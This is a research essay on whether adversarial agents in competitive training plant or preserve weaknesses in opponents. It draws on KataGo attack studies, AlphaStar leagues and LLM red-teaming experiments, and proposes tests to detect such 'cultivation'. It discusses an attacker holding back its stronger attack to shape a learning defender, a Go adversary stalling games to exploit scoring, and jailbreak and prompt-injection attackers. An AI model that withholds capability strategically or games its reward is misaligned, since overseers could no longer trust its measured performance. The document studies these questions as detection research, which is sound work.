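
### Positions that neither side tests

Self-play partners can jointly leave part of a game untested. KataGo's search makes this easy because it rarely explores moves to which the policy assigns a low probability. Below the first move of the tree, the search values an untried move at up to 0.2 less than the position it starts from. If the policy gives one move a probability of 90% and another 0.1%, and the favourite holds its value, the formula above gives the unlikely move its first playout only after roughly 30,000 playouts have passed through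 that position. But KataGo's self-play searches stopped at 1,000 positions in the 2019 run, and later at 1,500.

The random noise gives unlikely moves a better chance at the start of a search, but it usually produces one odd move at a time. In the game described above, White needed a plan that ran from move 20 to move 189. KataGo also used quick searches without noise on three quarters of its turns.

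Even when a ring does form in self-play, KataGo may learn the wrong lesson from it. The opponent uses the same network, which also evaluates the ring as safe, so it is unlikely to attack. If the ring survives, the final result and the ownership of each point both reinforce the error. If, to use invented numbers, a ring in danger formed in one game out of 10,000 and the opponent attacked it properly 1% of the time, 57 million games would contain about 5,700 such rings, and only 57 would be captured. The test games between old and new versions would not expose the problem either, since both would share it.

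This differs from one partner planting a weakness, because neither side has a winning attack to hold back and so neither gives anything up. Neither side gains from the neglect either, because the same network plays both colours and its wins and losses cancel, as they did in OpenAI Five. In the collusion that Pollack and Blair described, by contrast, the champion benefits from avoiding correction.

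The difference would be harder to see with two separate learners. If both overlooked an attack for months and one then found it by chance, the winner's record would look like a cultivator's, as the slow-learning kicker's did.

### Weaknesses that come and go between checkpoints

Some of KataGo's weaknesses changed as it trained. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against Latest and another against cp127, a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained against, even though Latest is the stronger player. Similarly, as the pass adversary trained against Latest, its win rate against cp127 fell to around 22%, while it still won nearly every game against Latest.

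The cyclic attack worked well against cp127 but poorly against cp39, a much earlier checkpoint. The team's expert doubted that cp39 was any better at detecting the trap. It made more defensive moves when far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. A program can therefore resist an attack because of its general style of play, without having learned to detect the threat.

These differences arose while KataGo was playing only itself, so weaknesses can appear between two checkpoints without an adversary in training. In a league such as AlphaStar's, an exploiter may therefore beat one version of a main agent and fail against earlier ones without having caused the weakness it uses.

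Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, suggest one way this might happen. They wanted to measure how badly a program does against its worst possible opponent. Calculating that opponent's strategy exactly would require going through the whole tree of possible games, which is infeasible for Go. But freezing one player leaves only one learner, so reinforcement learning with search can look for an approximate best response. Whatever that response wins is a lower bound on how exploitable the frozen player is. In two small games where they could calculate the exact answer, the neural-network version of the method found between 86% and 97% of the possible gain.

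They then applied it to an AlphaZero program they had trained themselves. In Go, the exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. AlphaZero's network rated the position a certain win, but under computer scoring AlphaZero had lost. In one case, a long search lowered AlphaZero's estimate for passing from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then the search had given passing so many playouts that the program passed anyway. Wang and colleagues cite later results against another copy of AlphaZero, in which the method won 90% of games without search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits.

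Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero saw boards like this only at the very start of self-play and then forgot that they led to a loss. They did not test this, but KataGo could forget in the same way because it trains on a moving window of recent games, and older ones drop out. If this happened, the self-play partners would have tested such positions early on and then stopped reaching them as their play improved.

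In chess, the method learned to beat an AlphaZero checkpoint from early in training, but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter won too rarely to start learning, so its failure is weak evidence that the later checkpoints had no exploitable weakness. Any search for planted weaknesses could fail for the same reason. Wang and colleagues designed their curriculum to overcome this difficulty. Without it, their adversary might have lost every game to KataGo and never found the blind spot.

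## Go: programs retrained against their attackers

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on positions from the attackers' games, and a later study trained copies of KataGo directly against a series of adversaries. Of all the published Go experiments, these come closest to meeting the conditions for cultivation, because the victim learns from one adversary's play and a later adversary then attacks the retrained victim.

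### KataGo's own defence

The cyclic adversary surrounds and captures a ring of KataGo's stones. Wu spent several hours choosing positions from its games where this attack was already under way. He also added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions. KataGo still played both sides, so the adversary influenced only how these games began.

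Training on the ring positions largely stopped the original adversary, which had won all 1,048 of its games against the 2022 network playing without search. Wang and colleagues found that against a network from May 2023, it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games when the network played without search and none of 400 games when the network used 1,600 visits per move. That network had used the ring positions for only the last 13% of its training.

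Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the defended networks for about 1,155 more V100 GPU-days. Its win rate against the May 2023 network recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the published sample game the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

Retraining lowered the adversary's win rate against the 2022 network from 97% to 56%, but the adversary still beat that network more often than it beat the defended one. The 2022 network had never trained on Wu's positions, so those positions can't have created the weakness the adversary was exploiting.

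### Attacks on later networks

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, starting with KataGo's own. They attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much defensive training as the May 2023 network. By then Wu had added ring positions found by online players to the collection, and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from positions in it.

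| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, compared with KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary from which the new one started.

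In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. Recapturing would repeat an earlier board position, which the "superko" rule forbids, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule makes illegal. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack works much less well when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 positions, since a larger search is more likely to reveal what follows the gift.

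The continuous adversary is a ring attacker trained against a series of KataGo networks. Over several months, the researchers kept replacing its opponent with the latest release. But Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training only in February 2024, after the researchers had finished training the versions they tested, so neither adversary's play could have affected the networks it later trained against.

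Training on the new positions worked, as it had with the earlier ones. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary, which captures a larger, oblong ring. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training. The big adversary therefore did not build on the continuous or gift adversaries, whose positions had just been used to retrain KataGo.

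The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary did. Pelrine, who had carried out the original attack by hand, beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with a large ring. That network predates the February 2024 positions, so the weakness existed before KataGo trained on them.

KataGo's training has continued since these tests. In spring 2026, its project site listed almost 93 million training games since November 2020. The strongest rated network at that time dated from March 2026. A contributor had trained it with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data. Tseng and colleagues tested neither this network nor the larger design that KataGo introduced in May 2024. KataGo's ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which may all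 share it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim and training an adversary. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. The researchers froze the latest adversary and trained the victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
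2. They froze the new victim and trained the adversary against it, gradually increasing the victim's search.

Both sides kept their parameters from one round to the next. In games against the adversary, the victim learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about a tenth of its new training data.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most victim search the adversary faced in training (visits) |
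|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The last column is a rough guide to each adversary's success, because an adversary usually had to win 75% of its training games at one level of search before moving to the next. In round 9, the researchers raised this threshold to 90% for the highest levels. They think that roughly 420 of the GPU-days in round 4 were unnecessary, because the adversary used them to train against an intermediate victim it could have skipped.

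Defending took much less compute than attacking, at 282 GPU-days in total compared with 5,114. In each round, the victim soon learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. Its training data included games from every previous round, which probably helped. It remained vulnerable with little search, and it rarely won every game even with more.

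The ninth adversary beat the ninth victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Nobody trained a further victim against this adversary. The ninth victim had lost some general strength, and the 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

Every adversary in the series captured a ring, but the stones inside it varied. The second adversary built a very large group inside the ring. In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary claimed territory and let the victim invade, which cut off a small group inside a ring of the victim's stones. In rounds 7 and 8, the inner group contained one or more kos, places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth adversary settled on a small diamond. A person could defend against any of these the same way, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

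### Whether an attack could pay off in a later round

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the study on FAR AI's site, compares the rounds to an arms race in cybersecurity. Human attackers may save their best method for later. Doing the same could also have helped an adversary in this experiment, because the victim would train against whatever attack it used.

The adversary had an incentive across rounds to win with the weaker of two attacks, so that the next victim would not learn to defend against the stronger one. AlphaStar's league exploiters could have done the same, but it would have been easier here because the adversary's successor always inherited its parameters, and no other adversary was training the victim and could expose the stronger attack in the meantime.

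The training procedure did not reward the adversary for acting on that incentive. The adversary trained against a frozen victim, its reward depended only on the current game, and it had stopped learning by the time the victim trained. An adversary that used its weaker attack would win less often, so training would favour the stronger attack. The researchers also trained only one line of adversaries, so selection could not favour a line that was better at influencing its victims. They always passed on the latest version of the adversary, without comparing how different versions would affect the next victim.

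Adversaries did learn behavior that their reward favored. The gift adversary, for example, learned to drag out games with long ko fights until they reached a 900-move limit. The training program then scored the board as it stood, which might not match the result of playing on. When the researchers began counting such games as losses, the share that reached the limit dropped from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they penalized these games more than ordinary losses. The adversary's learning algorithm could reward stalling because the benefit came in the same game, but it could not reward behavior in this way if the benefit came only in the next round.

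#### Three weak rounds before a strong one

The results nevertheless show a pattern that resembles a sacrifice. The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against victims with 16 or more visits. Each later victim trained against these weak attacks, and then the ninth adversary did well even at high levels of search. The ninth adversary could also beat the victims from rounds 5, 6 and 8, so those victims had been vulnerable to a stronger attack than the earlier adversaries found.

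This would be cultivation only if the earlier adversaries had been capable of the stronger attack and passed it over. Tseng and colleagues think it more likely that they got stuck improving the first attack that worked somewhat. The adversaries in rounds 6 and 8 also received less than a third of the training that the ninth did. Round 5 was not short, so a lack of training can't explain all three. During round 9, the researchers also changed several settings to make the victim play in training more as it did in tests.

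The researchers questioned whether victims learned much from training against such weak adversaries. If they didn't, those rounds may have helped preserve the weakness that the ninth adversary exploited. That influence would be accidental unless an adversary had held back because of the effect on the next victim. Nobody tested whether the weak adversaries could play the stronger attack.

#### Adversaries from outside the series

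Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the ninth victim that had never played the eight earlier victims. The first started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned the ring attack. It discovered its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The second started from the finished original adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, the two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games, respectively.

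The ninth adversary's 59% at 4,096 visits is far higher. Its predecessors may have prepared the victim for it, but it had also received about five times as much training as the first outsider and three times as much as the second, including the training of the versions each started from. Small differences in starting point and schedule also seemed to strongly affect which adversaries coped with high search.

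Comparing the victim with KataGo's December 2023 network helps to separate these explanations. That network had trained on positions from the original adversary, but not on any games from the nine rounds. If the ninth adversary's advantage came from a habit that the victim had learned from playing earlier adversaries, it should have had little success against this network. Instead it won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against the network. At least part of its success must have come from weaknesses that the victim and the December 2023 network shared.

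### Why a new weakness does not show that an adversary planted it

An adversary in training needs only one attack that works. Suppose a victim has three flaws, and attacks on them would win 90%, 80% and 70% of games. The first adversary learns the 90% attack, and its training does little to push it toward the others. Once the victim has learned to defend against that attack, the next adversary learns the 80% one. The victim had this second flaw from the start and now has two flaws instead of three, though the second attack may look like evidence of a new weakness.

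This explanation and planting predict different results against earlier victims. If training against one adversary had planted the flaw that the next adversary exploited, the next adversary's attack should fail against a victim from before that training. In the nine rounds, adversaries generally beat all the earlier victims, and the ninth beat every victim in the series even at 4,096 visits. By the end of a round, the adversary was no longer training on games against those earlier victims, because the previous round's data had left its training set. The adversaries were therefore mostly exploiting weaknesses that existed before the most recent defensive training.

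However, if an adversary had only preserved a flaw, the earlier victims would have it too. The argument against preservation is instead that the training procedure never rewarded an adversary for leaving a flaw alone.

The gift attack is a better candidate for a weakness that defensive training created. The gift adversary beat the December 2023 network but won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network searched only four positions per move. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions from the gift attack, though Tseng and colleagues give no measurements from his check. To win, the adversary must first steer its opponent into such a position, and it had learned to do this against only one network. Wu thinks this specialisation is the more likely reason it failed elsewhere.

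Even if defensive training had created the gift weakness, the gift adversary's games couldn't have introduced it, because KataGo had not trained on them when the adversary first won with the attack. The gift adversary's parameters came from an early version of the original cyclic adversary, which trained before KataGo had learned from any attacker's games.

The third defence, a Go program built on a vision transformer, developed a weakness even though it learned only from its own self-play games, with no adversary in training. The original cyclic adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After a further 409 GPU-days of training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

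Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of the transformer program saved throughout its training. Vulnerability to both adversaries appeared early and showed no sign of falling. As the program became stronger overall, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary. A small convolutional program trained in the same way, also without playing any adversary, followed the same pattern.

As with KataGo, the error depended on a closed ring. The researchers built a winning position for Black on an 11×11 board, but the transformer program gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%.

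Defensive training may still create weaknesses by accident, because it changes parameters that the network also uses elsewhere. The ninth victim's weaker general play could be an example. But Tseng and colleagues report no comparison with a victim given the same amount of extra training through self-play alone, so something else about the extra training could be the cause.

It is also unclear how far the defences narrowed the original weakness. The continuous adversary used almost the same shape inside the ring every time, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it. But the big adversary then beat the same network with a different shape after much less additional training. The researchers guess that the continuous adversary had happened to converge on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

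A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, suggests that KataGo might either almost understand these positions and need only a few corrections, or have so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. Later results support the second possibility, at least for rings. Defences worked well against attacks KataGo had seen, but KataGo did not learn the general rule that a person can use against all of them. With so many variations left to find, adversaries could keep winning after each defence without having planted any weaknesses in KataGo.

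## Analyses that could detect cultivation

Six comparisons could distinguish cultivation from exploitation. One is testing each new adversary against older victims, which is how Tseng and colleagues learned the most about the origin of KataGo's weaknesses. No single comparison covers all four conditions for cultivation, so a convincing case would need several.

| Test | Expected if the adversary cultivated the weakness | Expected if it only exploited the weakness |
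|---|---|---|
| Stop the opponent's learning and retrain the adversary | The adversary's costly moves disappear | The moves stay, or fade just as fast against an opponent that still learns |
| Train a fresh exploiter with equal compute | The long-lived adversary does better, but only against its own training partner | The fresh exploiter does about as well |
| Retrain the opponent without the adversary's games | The weakness vanishes | The weakness comes back |
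| Search the training logs | Losses to an opponent come before unusual gains against that same opponent | Losses and later gains are unrelated |
| Play all checkpoints against each other | The weakness appears after the adversary began giving up wins | The weakness is older |
| Probe the adversary's network | The network holds, and uses, information about what the opponent is learning | It holds information only about how the opponent plays now |

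### Games are cheap and training runs are not

Most of these tests come down to comparing two win rates. Suppose an adversary normally wins 50% of its games against an opponent, and researchers want to know whether it is now winning only 40%. The number of games they need in each condition is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5% (the significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size (the power). The result is 2.8² × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 games per condition. An AlphaStar exploiter could play that many in less than a minute. Smaller effects take many more games. The single percentage point that a Capture the Flag agent might have gained from one weakened rival would take about 39,000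 per condition.

However, those games provide evidence only about the agents that played them. To find out whether an adversary's play causes a weakness, researchers have to train opponents with and without that adversary, but two training runs can end differently by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016, which could have been mistaken for a difference between algorithms.

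If an opponent's weakness varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 17 runs per condition, with 385 games to measure each run. Playing a million games per run would only reduce the number of runs to 16 per condition, because measuring with 385 games already adds little error. For two conditions, running AlphaStar's 44-day league 34 times in sequence would take just over four years.

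Researchers rarely know the spread between runs in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating it with a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many seeds are needed to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give similar guidance for reinforcement learning and warn that the error rates can be wrong when the data break the statistical test's assumptions. Researchers can save compute by branching short runs from one saved checkpoint instead of training each opponent from the beginning.

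### Stopping the opponent's learning

For this test, researchers copy an adversary at the point where it seems to be making moves that give up wins. One copy continues training against the learning opponent, and another trains against a frozen copy of that opponent. If those moves helped the adversary by changing what the opponent learned, they are useless against the frozen copy, and training should remove them. The adversary has to keep training because most networks with fixed parameters would repeat their old moves. Khan and colleagues' Shaper could skip the extra training because its memory let it detect that its opponent had stopped changing.

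The moves could also disappear because a frozen opponent is an easier target. The adversary may find its best attack sooner and drop weaker ones that it had used only because it had found nothing better. A stricter control would replay a series of opponent checkpoints recorded in another run. This opponent also changes over time, but the adversary cannot influence the changes. If the adversary keeps these moves against a responsive opponent but drops them against the recording, influence over the opponent is the likely reason.

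Researchers have already compared frozen and learning opponents in language models, though not to detect cultivation. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes prompts meant to make a defender model break its rules, and a judge model decides whether each prompt succeeded. Both the attacker and the defender can learn from the verdicts. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) asked why attackers trained this way write increasingly similar prompts.

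In each iteration, Tava's attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, and its only reward was success. There were three runs of 24 iterations. The defender learned after every second iteration in one run and stayed frozen in another. The third run had a learning defender but halved the attacker's learning rate. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of prompts for the same request, relative to the untrained attacker:

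| Defender | Diversity after 12 iterations | Diversity after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Learning, with the slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker narrowed its range of attacks even against the frozen defender, where holding some back could achieve nothing. Narrowing against a learning defender therefore does not by itself show that the attacker was holding back attacks to keep the defender from learning to block them. Tava's explanation is that rewarding success alone probably reinforces whatever has worked before. In all three runs, prompts that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender was learning.

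The experiment has only one run per condition. In the first two iterations, before the defender's first update, the runs with the learning and frozen defenders had the same settings and seed, yet their diversity scores differed by 0.16. Later scores seem steadier, since Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found final values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three earlier runs with a learning defender. The defender also took only about 12 small steps per update, so a faster learner might affect the attacker differently.

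Freezing the defender had a larger effect in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but when one model learned both roles, no tactic made up more than 30%. Stopping a defender's learning can therefore greatly change an attacker's behaviour without any cultivation, which is the reason for the control with recorded checkpoints.

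### Comparing the adversary with a fresh exploiter

An adversary that has planted a weakness in its opponent should do better against that opponent than a new adversary would. To test this, researchers could freeze the opponent while the original adversary is winning, then train a new adversary against it with as much compute as the original has used. They also need to test both adversaries against an opponent that never trained with the original, because if the original does better against both opponents, it may simply be the stronger player.

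Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, provide most of this comparison for language models. They trained an attacker and a defender together, rewarding the attacker for using varied strategies, and compared the pair with one from an earlier system called MAGIC. Each attacker rewrote 600 harmful requests, and the table gives the share that succeeded:

| Attacker | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender | Average of four unrelated models |
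|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.50% | 10.33% | 33.46% |
| MAGIC's, after 300 steps | 3.83% | 3.67% | 14.33% |
| DACE's, after 300 steps | 16.33% | 5.33% | 67.71% |

Neither trained attacker had a special advantage over its own partner. MAGIC's attacker did worse than the untrained one against every defender. DACE's attacker did much better than the untrained one against unrelated models and somewhat better against MAGIC's defender, but only about half as well against its own partner. One would expect this if DACE's defender had learned to resist the attacker it trained with.

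A cultivator that was still making its sacrifice would also score badly against its partner. However, DACE's attacker writes its prompt without seeing which defender will receive it, so it could not have held back against its partner alone. The comparison falls short of the full test because it used an untrained attacker, whereas a proper fresh exploiter would have as much training as its rival.

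Matching compute can take thousands of GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues' ninth Go adversary had used more than 5,000 across nine rounds of training, so a newcomer would need about as many. A fresh exploiter may also get stuck on a poor attack by chance, which would make its rival look like a cultivator.

An attack that works on only one opponent also doesn't imply that the attacker shaped that opponent. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model that looks for ways to plant instructions in material that another model will read. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that trained against nine frozen defenders, which could not learn from it. It still found attacks specific to individual defenders, and many of these failed on the others.

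### Retraining the opponent without the adversary

The most direct way to test whether an adversary caused a weakness in its opponent is to start from a copy of the opponent saved before the two met. Researchers train this copy twice, once against the adversary and once against a substitute that supplies the same number of games, then check both trained versions for the weakness.

The choice of substitute affects what the test can detect. Extra self-play shows what the opponent would have learned on its own. Tseng and colleagues do not report this comparison for their retrained Go programs. An ordinary exploiter that always uses its strongest attack is a better substitute for testing whether the adversary preserved a weakness by not exploiting it. If it did, the weakness should survive training with the adversary but not with the exploiter.

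To remove the adversary's games from training, researchers need to have the opponent generate new games rather than train it on the rest of a stored log, because the opponent would soon play differently from the version that produced the logged games. In a league, other agents may also have changed in response to the adversary, so capturing those indirect effects requires rerunning the whole league.

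An adversary trained against the original opponent may do worse against the retrained one merely because the two have never played. Measuring the weakness after retraining therefore requires training a new adversary against each version with equal compute. In the Go experiment, retraining a victim took as little as 8 GPU-days, but training an adversary took at least 238. Training one for each of 34 victims would therefore take at least 8,000 GPU-days.

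Even a clear positive result does not prove cultivation. The kicker that was slow to stop shooting left would pass this test, because the keeper would not have learned to dive left without that kicker. The test establishes what caused the weakness, but researchers still need evidence that the adversary passed up a better option.

### Searching training logs for sacrifices

Analyzing match logs takes the least work, if they record who played whom and when. For each period, researchers can estimate how often the adversary could have won and subtract how often it did. They can then check whether a shortfall against one opponent is followed by an unusual gain against that opponent, but not against similar opponents the adversary rarely met.

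The difficult part is estimating what the adversary could have done at the time. One way is to load its old checkpoint and start games with the stronger attack already under way. If the old checkpoint can't finish the attack, it was not holding the attack back. If it can, brief retraining shows whether it could also have quickly learned to set the attack up.

Ordinary competitive training contains many losses that look like sacrifices. Wallace and colleagues' plot of attack success during a large self-play run shows dips followed by recoveries. They link the dips to defenders learning to block one kind of attack before the attacker moved on to another. A search for losses followed by gains would flag these episodes, even though the attacker may have been winning as often as it could throughout.

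AlphaStar's league contains another misleading pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues noticed that its earliest players behave as if designed to lose, although none of them tried to. Every later player trained to beat these early ones, which never had a chance to learn a defence. A table of results could therefore make them look like deliberate losers whose descendants later benefited.

Searching many pairs of agents will also produce false alarms. Capture the Flag had 30 agents, or 435 pairs, and each agent had about 450 intervals of 1,000 games. That makes almost 196,000 combinations of pair and interval, of which a test at 5% significance would flag nearly 9,800 by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm at 5% would raise the number of games needed per condition from 385 to about 1,760, but two particular agents would have faced each other in only about 70 games per interval. A log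 search in such a system can identify episodes to investigate with other tests, but it can't show whether they were sacrifices.

### Dating a weakness from saved checkpoints

Playing every checkpoint of the adversary against every checkpoint of the opponent produces a table of win rates. The row for one attack shows the earliest version of the opponent it works against. If that version predates the adversary, the adversary did not create the weakness.

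With 20 checkpoints on each side, playing 385 games per pairing takes 154,000 games. A whole league would take many more. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analyses a table of results between 888 AlphaStar players, arranged roughly in training order. Playing 385 games for each of its roughly 394,000 pairings would take about 152 million games.

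Yu et al. (DACE) and Wallace et al. (GPT-Red) made such tables for language models. In DACE, each attacker succeeded less often against later defenders than against earlier ones. If training had given a later defender a serious new weakness, at least one attacker should have succeeded more often against it than against earlier ones. In GPT-Red, later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defender checkpoints, old and new. An attacker that relied on weaknesses it had recently created in the defender should have improved mainly against recent checkpoints.

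These results count against cultivation as a major source of the attackers' success, but averages can hide a specific weakness. The success rates in DACE's table were also low, between 1.56% and 3.44% for attackers and defenders from the same round, and distinguishing a rate of 1.9% from one of 3.4% takes about 1,800 attempts per condition.

Yu and colleagues also define a measure of forgetting, which is the average change in success rate when attacks that succeeded at an earlier time t₀ are tried on the defender at a later time t. Suppose three attacks worked 60%, 50% and 40% of the time at t₀ and work 30%, 20% and 70% of the time at t. The average has fallen by 10 percentage points, although the defender has become much more vulnerable to the third attack. To find out when a weakness appeared, researchers would need to track each attack separately. They should also retest each attack at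 t₀, because an attack that entered the set after one lucky success would otherwise appear to have become less effective.

A weakness that looks new may be one that the opponent had early in training, lost, and regained through forgetting while the adversary was active. Testing only the checkpoints around the suspected sacrifice would miss the earlier appearance, so the table should go back to the start of training.

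Cycles have a similar effect. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts the rock-paper-scissors cycles that pass through each strategy. It builds a matrix A with a 1 wherever the row's strategy beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. Each diagonal entry of A³ is the number of three-step routes from a strategy back to itself, which is the number of cycles through that strategy. If the adversary and its opponent belong to many cycles, a weakness that appears after a run of losses is unsurprising.

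When an agent discovers an attack that both sides had missed, its earlier failure to use the attack may look like restraint. But showing that the opponent's weakness is old does not rule out cultivation, since the adversary may have kept the opponent from repairing it. An attack may also fail on an old checkpoint that has the weakness because the adversary has specialised, as the gift adversary in Go seems to have done.

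### Looking for the opponent's learning inside the adversary

A probe is a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Jaderberg and colleagues used probes to study what Capture the Flag agents represented about the current game. Researchers could look for cultivation by testing whether a probe can predict from the adversary's activity whether its opponent is learning or frozen, or which habit the opponent will acquire next.

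A probe that can tell learning opponents from frozen ones is weak evidence of cultivation by itself, because learning opponents may play less consistently and almost any network that processes their moves will carry some trace of this. A second probe, trained on an adversary that has met only frozen opponents, provides a baseline. Researchers could then alter the activity the probe reads so that the network treats a learning opponent as frozen. If the disadvantageous moves stop, the adversary was using the information to decide when to make them.

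Recording activity is easy, but the sample size is the number of opponents, not the number of positions. A probe trained on thousands of positions from the same few opponents can learn to recognise each opponent's style, so it should be tested on opponents that were not in its training data. With equal numbers of learning and frozen opponents, distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing takes about 194 opponents.

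A failed probe rules out little. Selection could spread play that profits from an opponent's learning without the adversary representing that learning at all.

### Checking the tests on a known cultivator

Each test should be tried on an agent that is known to shape its opponent. Otherwise, a negative result could mean that the test is too weak. Krueger and colleagues kept their unit tests for hidden incentives simple for the same reason.

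M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma is a good first choice because it met all four conditions. ShapeLLM could serve as a version with language models. For the log search, a kicker scripted to shoot left for the first half of the series would be enough. The trial should also include agents known not to cultivate, such as the slow-learning kicker and an exploiter facing an opponent that already has a bad habit.

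These innocent agents matter because cultivators may be rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of cultivators and 5% of other adversaries, and one adversary in 100 is a cultivator. Only about one flagged adversary in seven would be a cultivator. A second test helps most if its errors differ from those of the first. Searching logs and dating checkpoints can both misclassify a cycle as cultivation, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and retraining without the adversary.

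A test for cultivation has to be tried on a large network, because results from small games will not show whether it works there. In Go, researchers could create a cultivator by training several lines of adversaries and keeping the line whose successors win most often in the next round. They would first have to confirm that this line had learned to influence its victims. If a test then failed to flag it, that test would be of little use for ruling out cultivation in other Go adversaries.

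#### When a negative result means little

Finding no cultivation is unsurprising if the training procedure gave an adversary no credit for influencing its opponent. A negative result for AlphaStar's main exploiters would mostly confirm what their resets already imply. It would provide little evidence about an adversary rewarded for its results over hundreds of games.

The same objection applies to the language-model experiments. GPT-Red could try attacks on a defender before submitting one, but OpenAI discarded the trial attempts, so the defender learned nothing from them. Training rewarded GPT-Red only for the attack it submitted. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and defender learn in alternating phases, and the defender stays frozen while the attacker learns. The attacker meets the changed defender in the next phase, as the Go adversaries met each retrained victim,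 but its current reward doesn't depend on that later meeting.

Sharing parameters also limits what an attacker can gain from cultivating a defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, one model played both roles, so it would mostly have been exploiting itself. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate attacker and defender models, and their rewards need not be exact opposites. An attacker in this setup could benefit over time from influencing what the defender learns, and the limits on steering a learner in a zero-sum game need not apply. Finding no cultivation would be much more informative if such an attacker were scored over several defender updates.

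### What existing material permits

Go is the easiest case to investigate further because KataGo's networks span several years and its self-play data are public. Researchers can try an attack on old networks to find out when a weakness appeared, or retrain a network with and without positions from the attackers' games. With the adversaries' saved parameters, researchers could also probe these networks and check whether the weak ones in the nine-round experiment were able to play the stronger attack.

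Hide-and-seek is small enough to retrain. OpenAI released the code for its environment, and a run with the standard settings reached ramp defence in 34 hours. Thirty-four such runs would take about 48 days one after another. These runs would be enough to train hiders against frozen, learning and recorded seekers, and to compare seekers that had relied on ramps with seekers that never had access to them.

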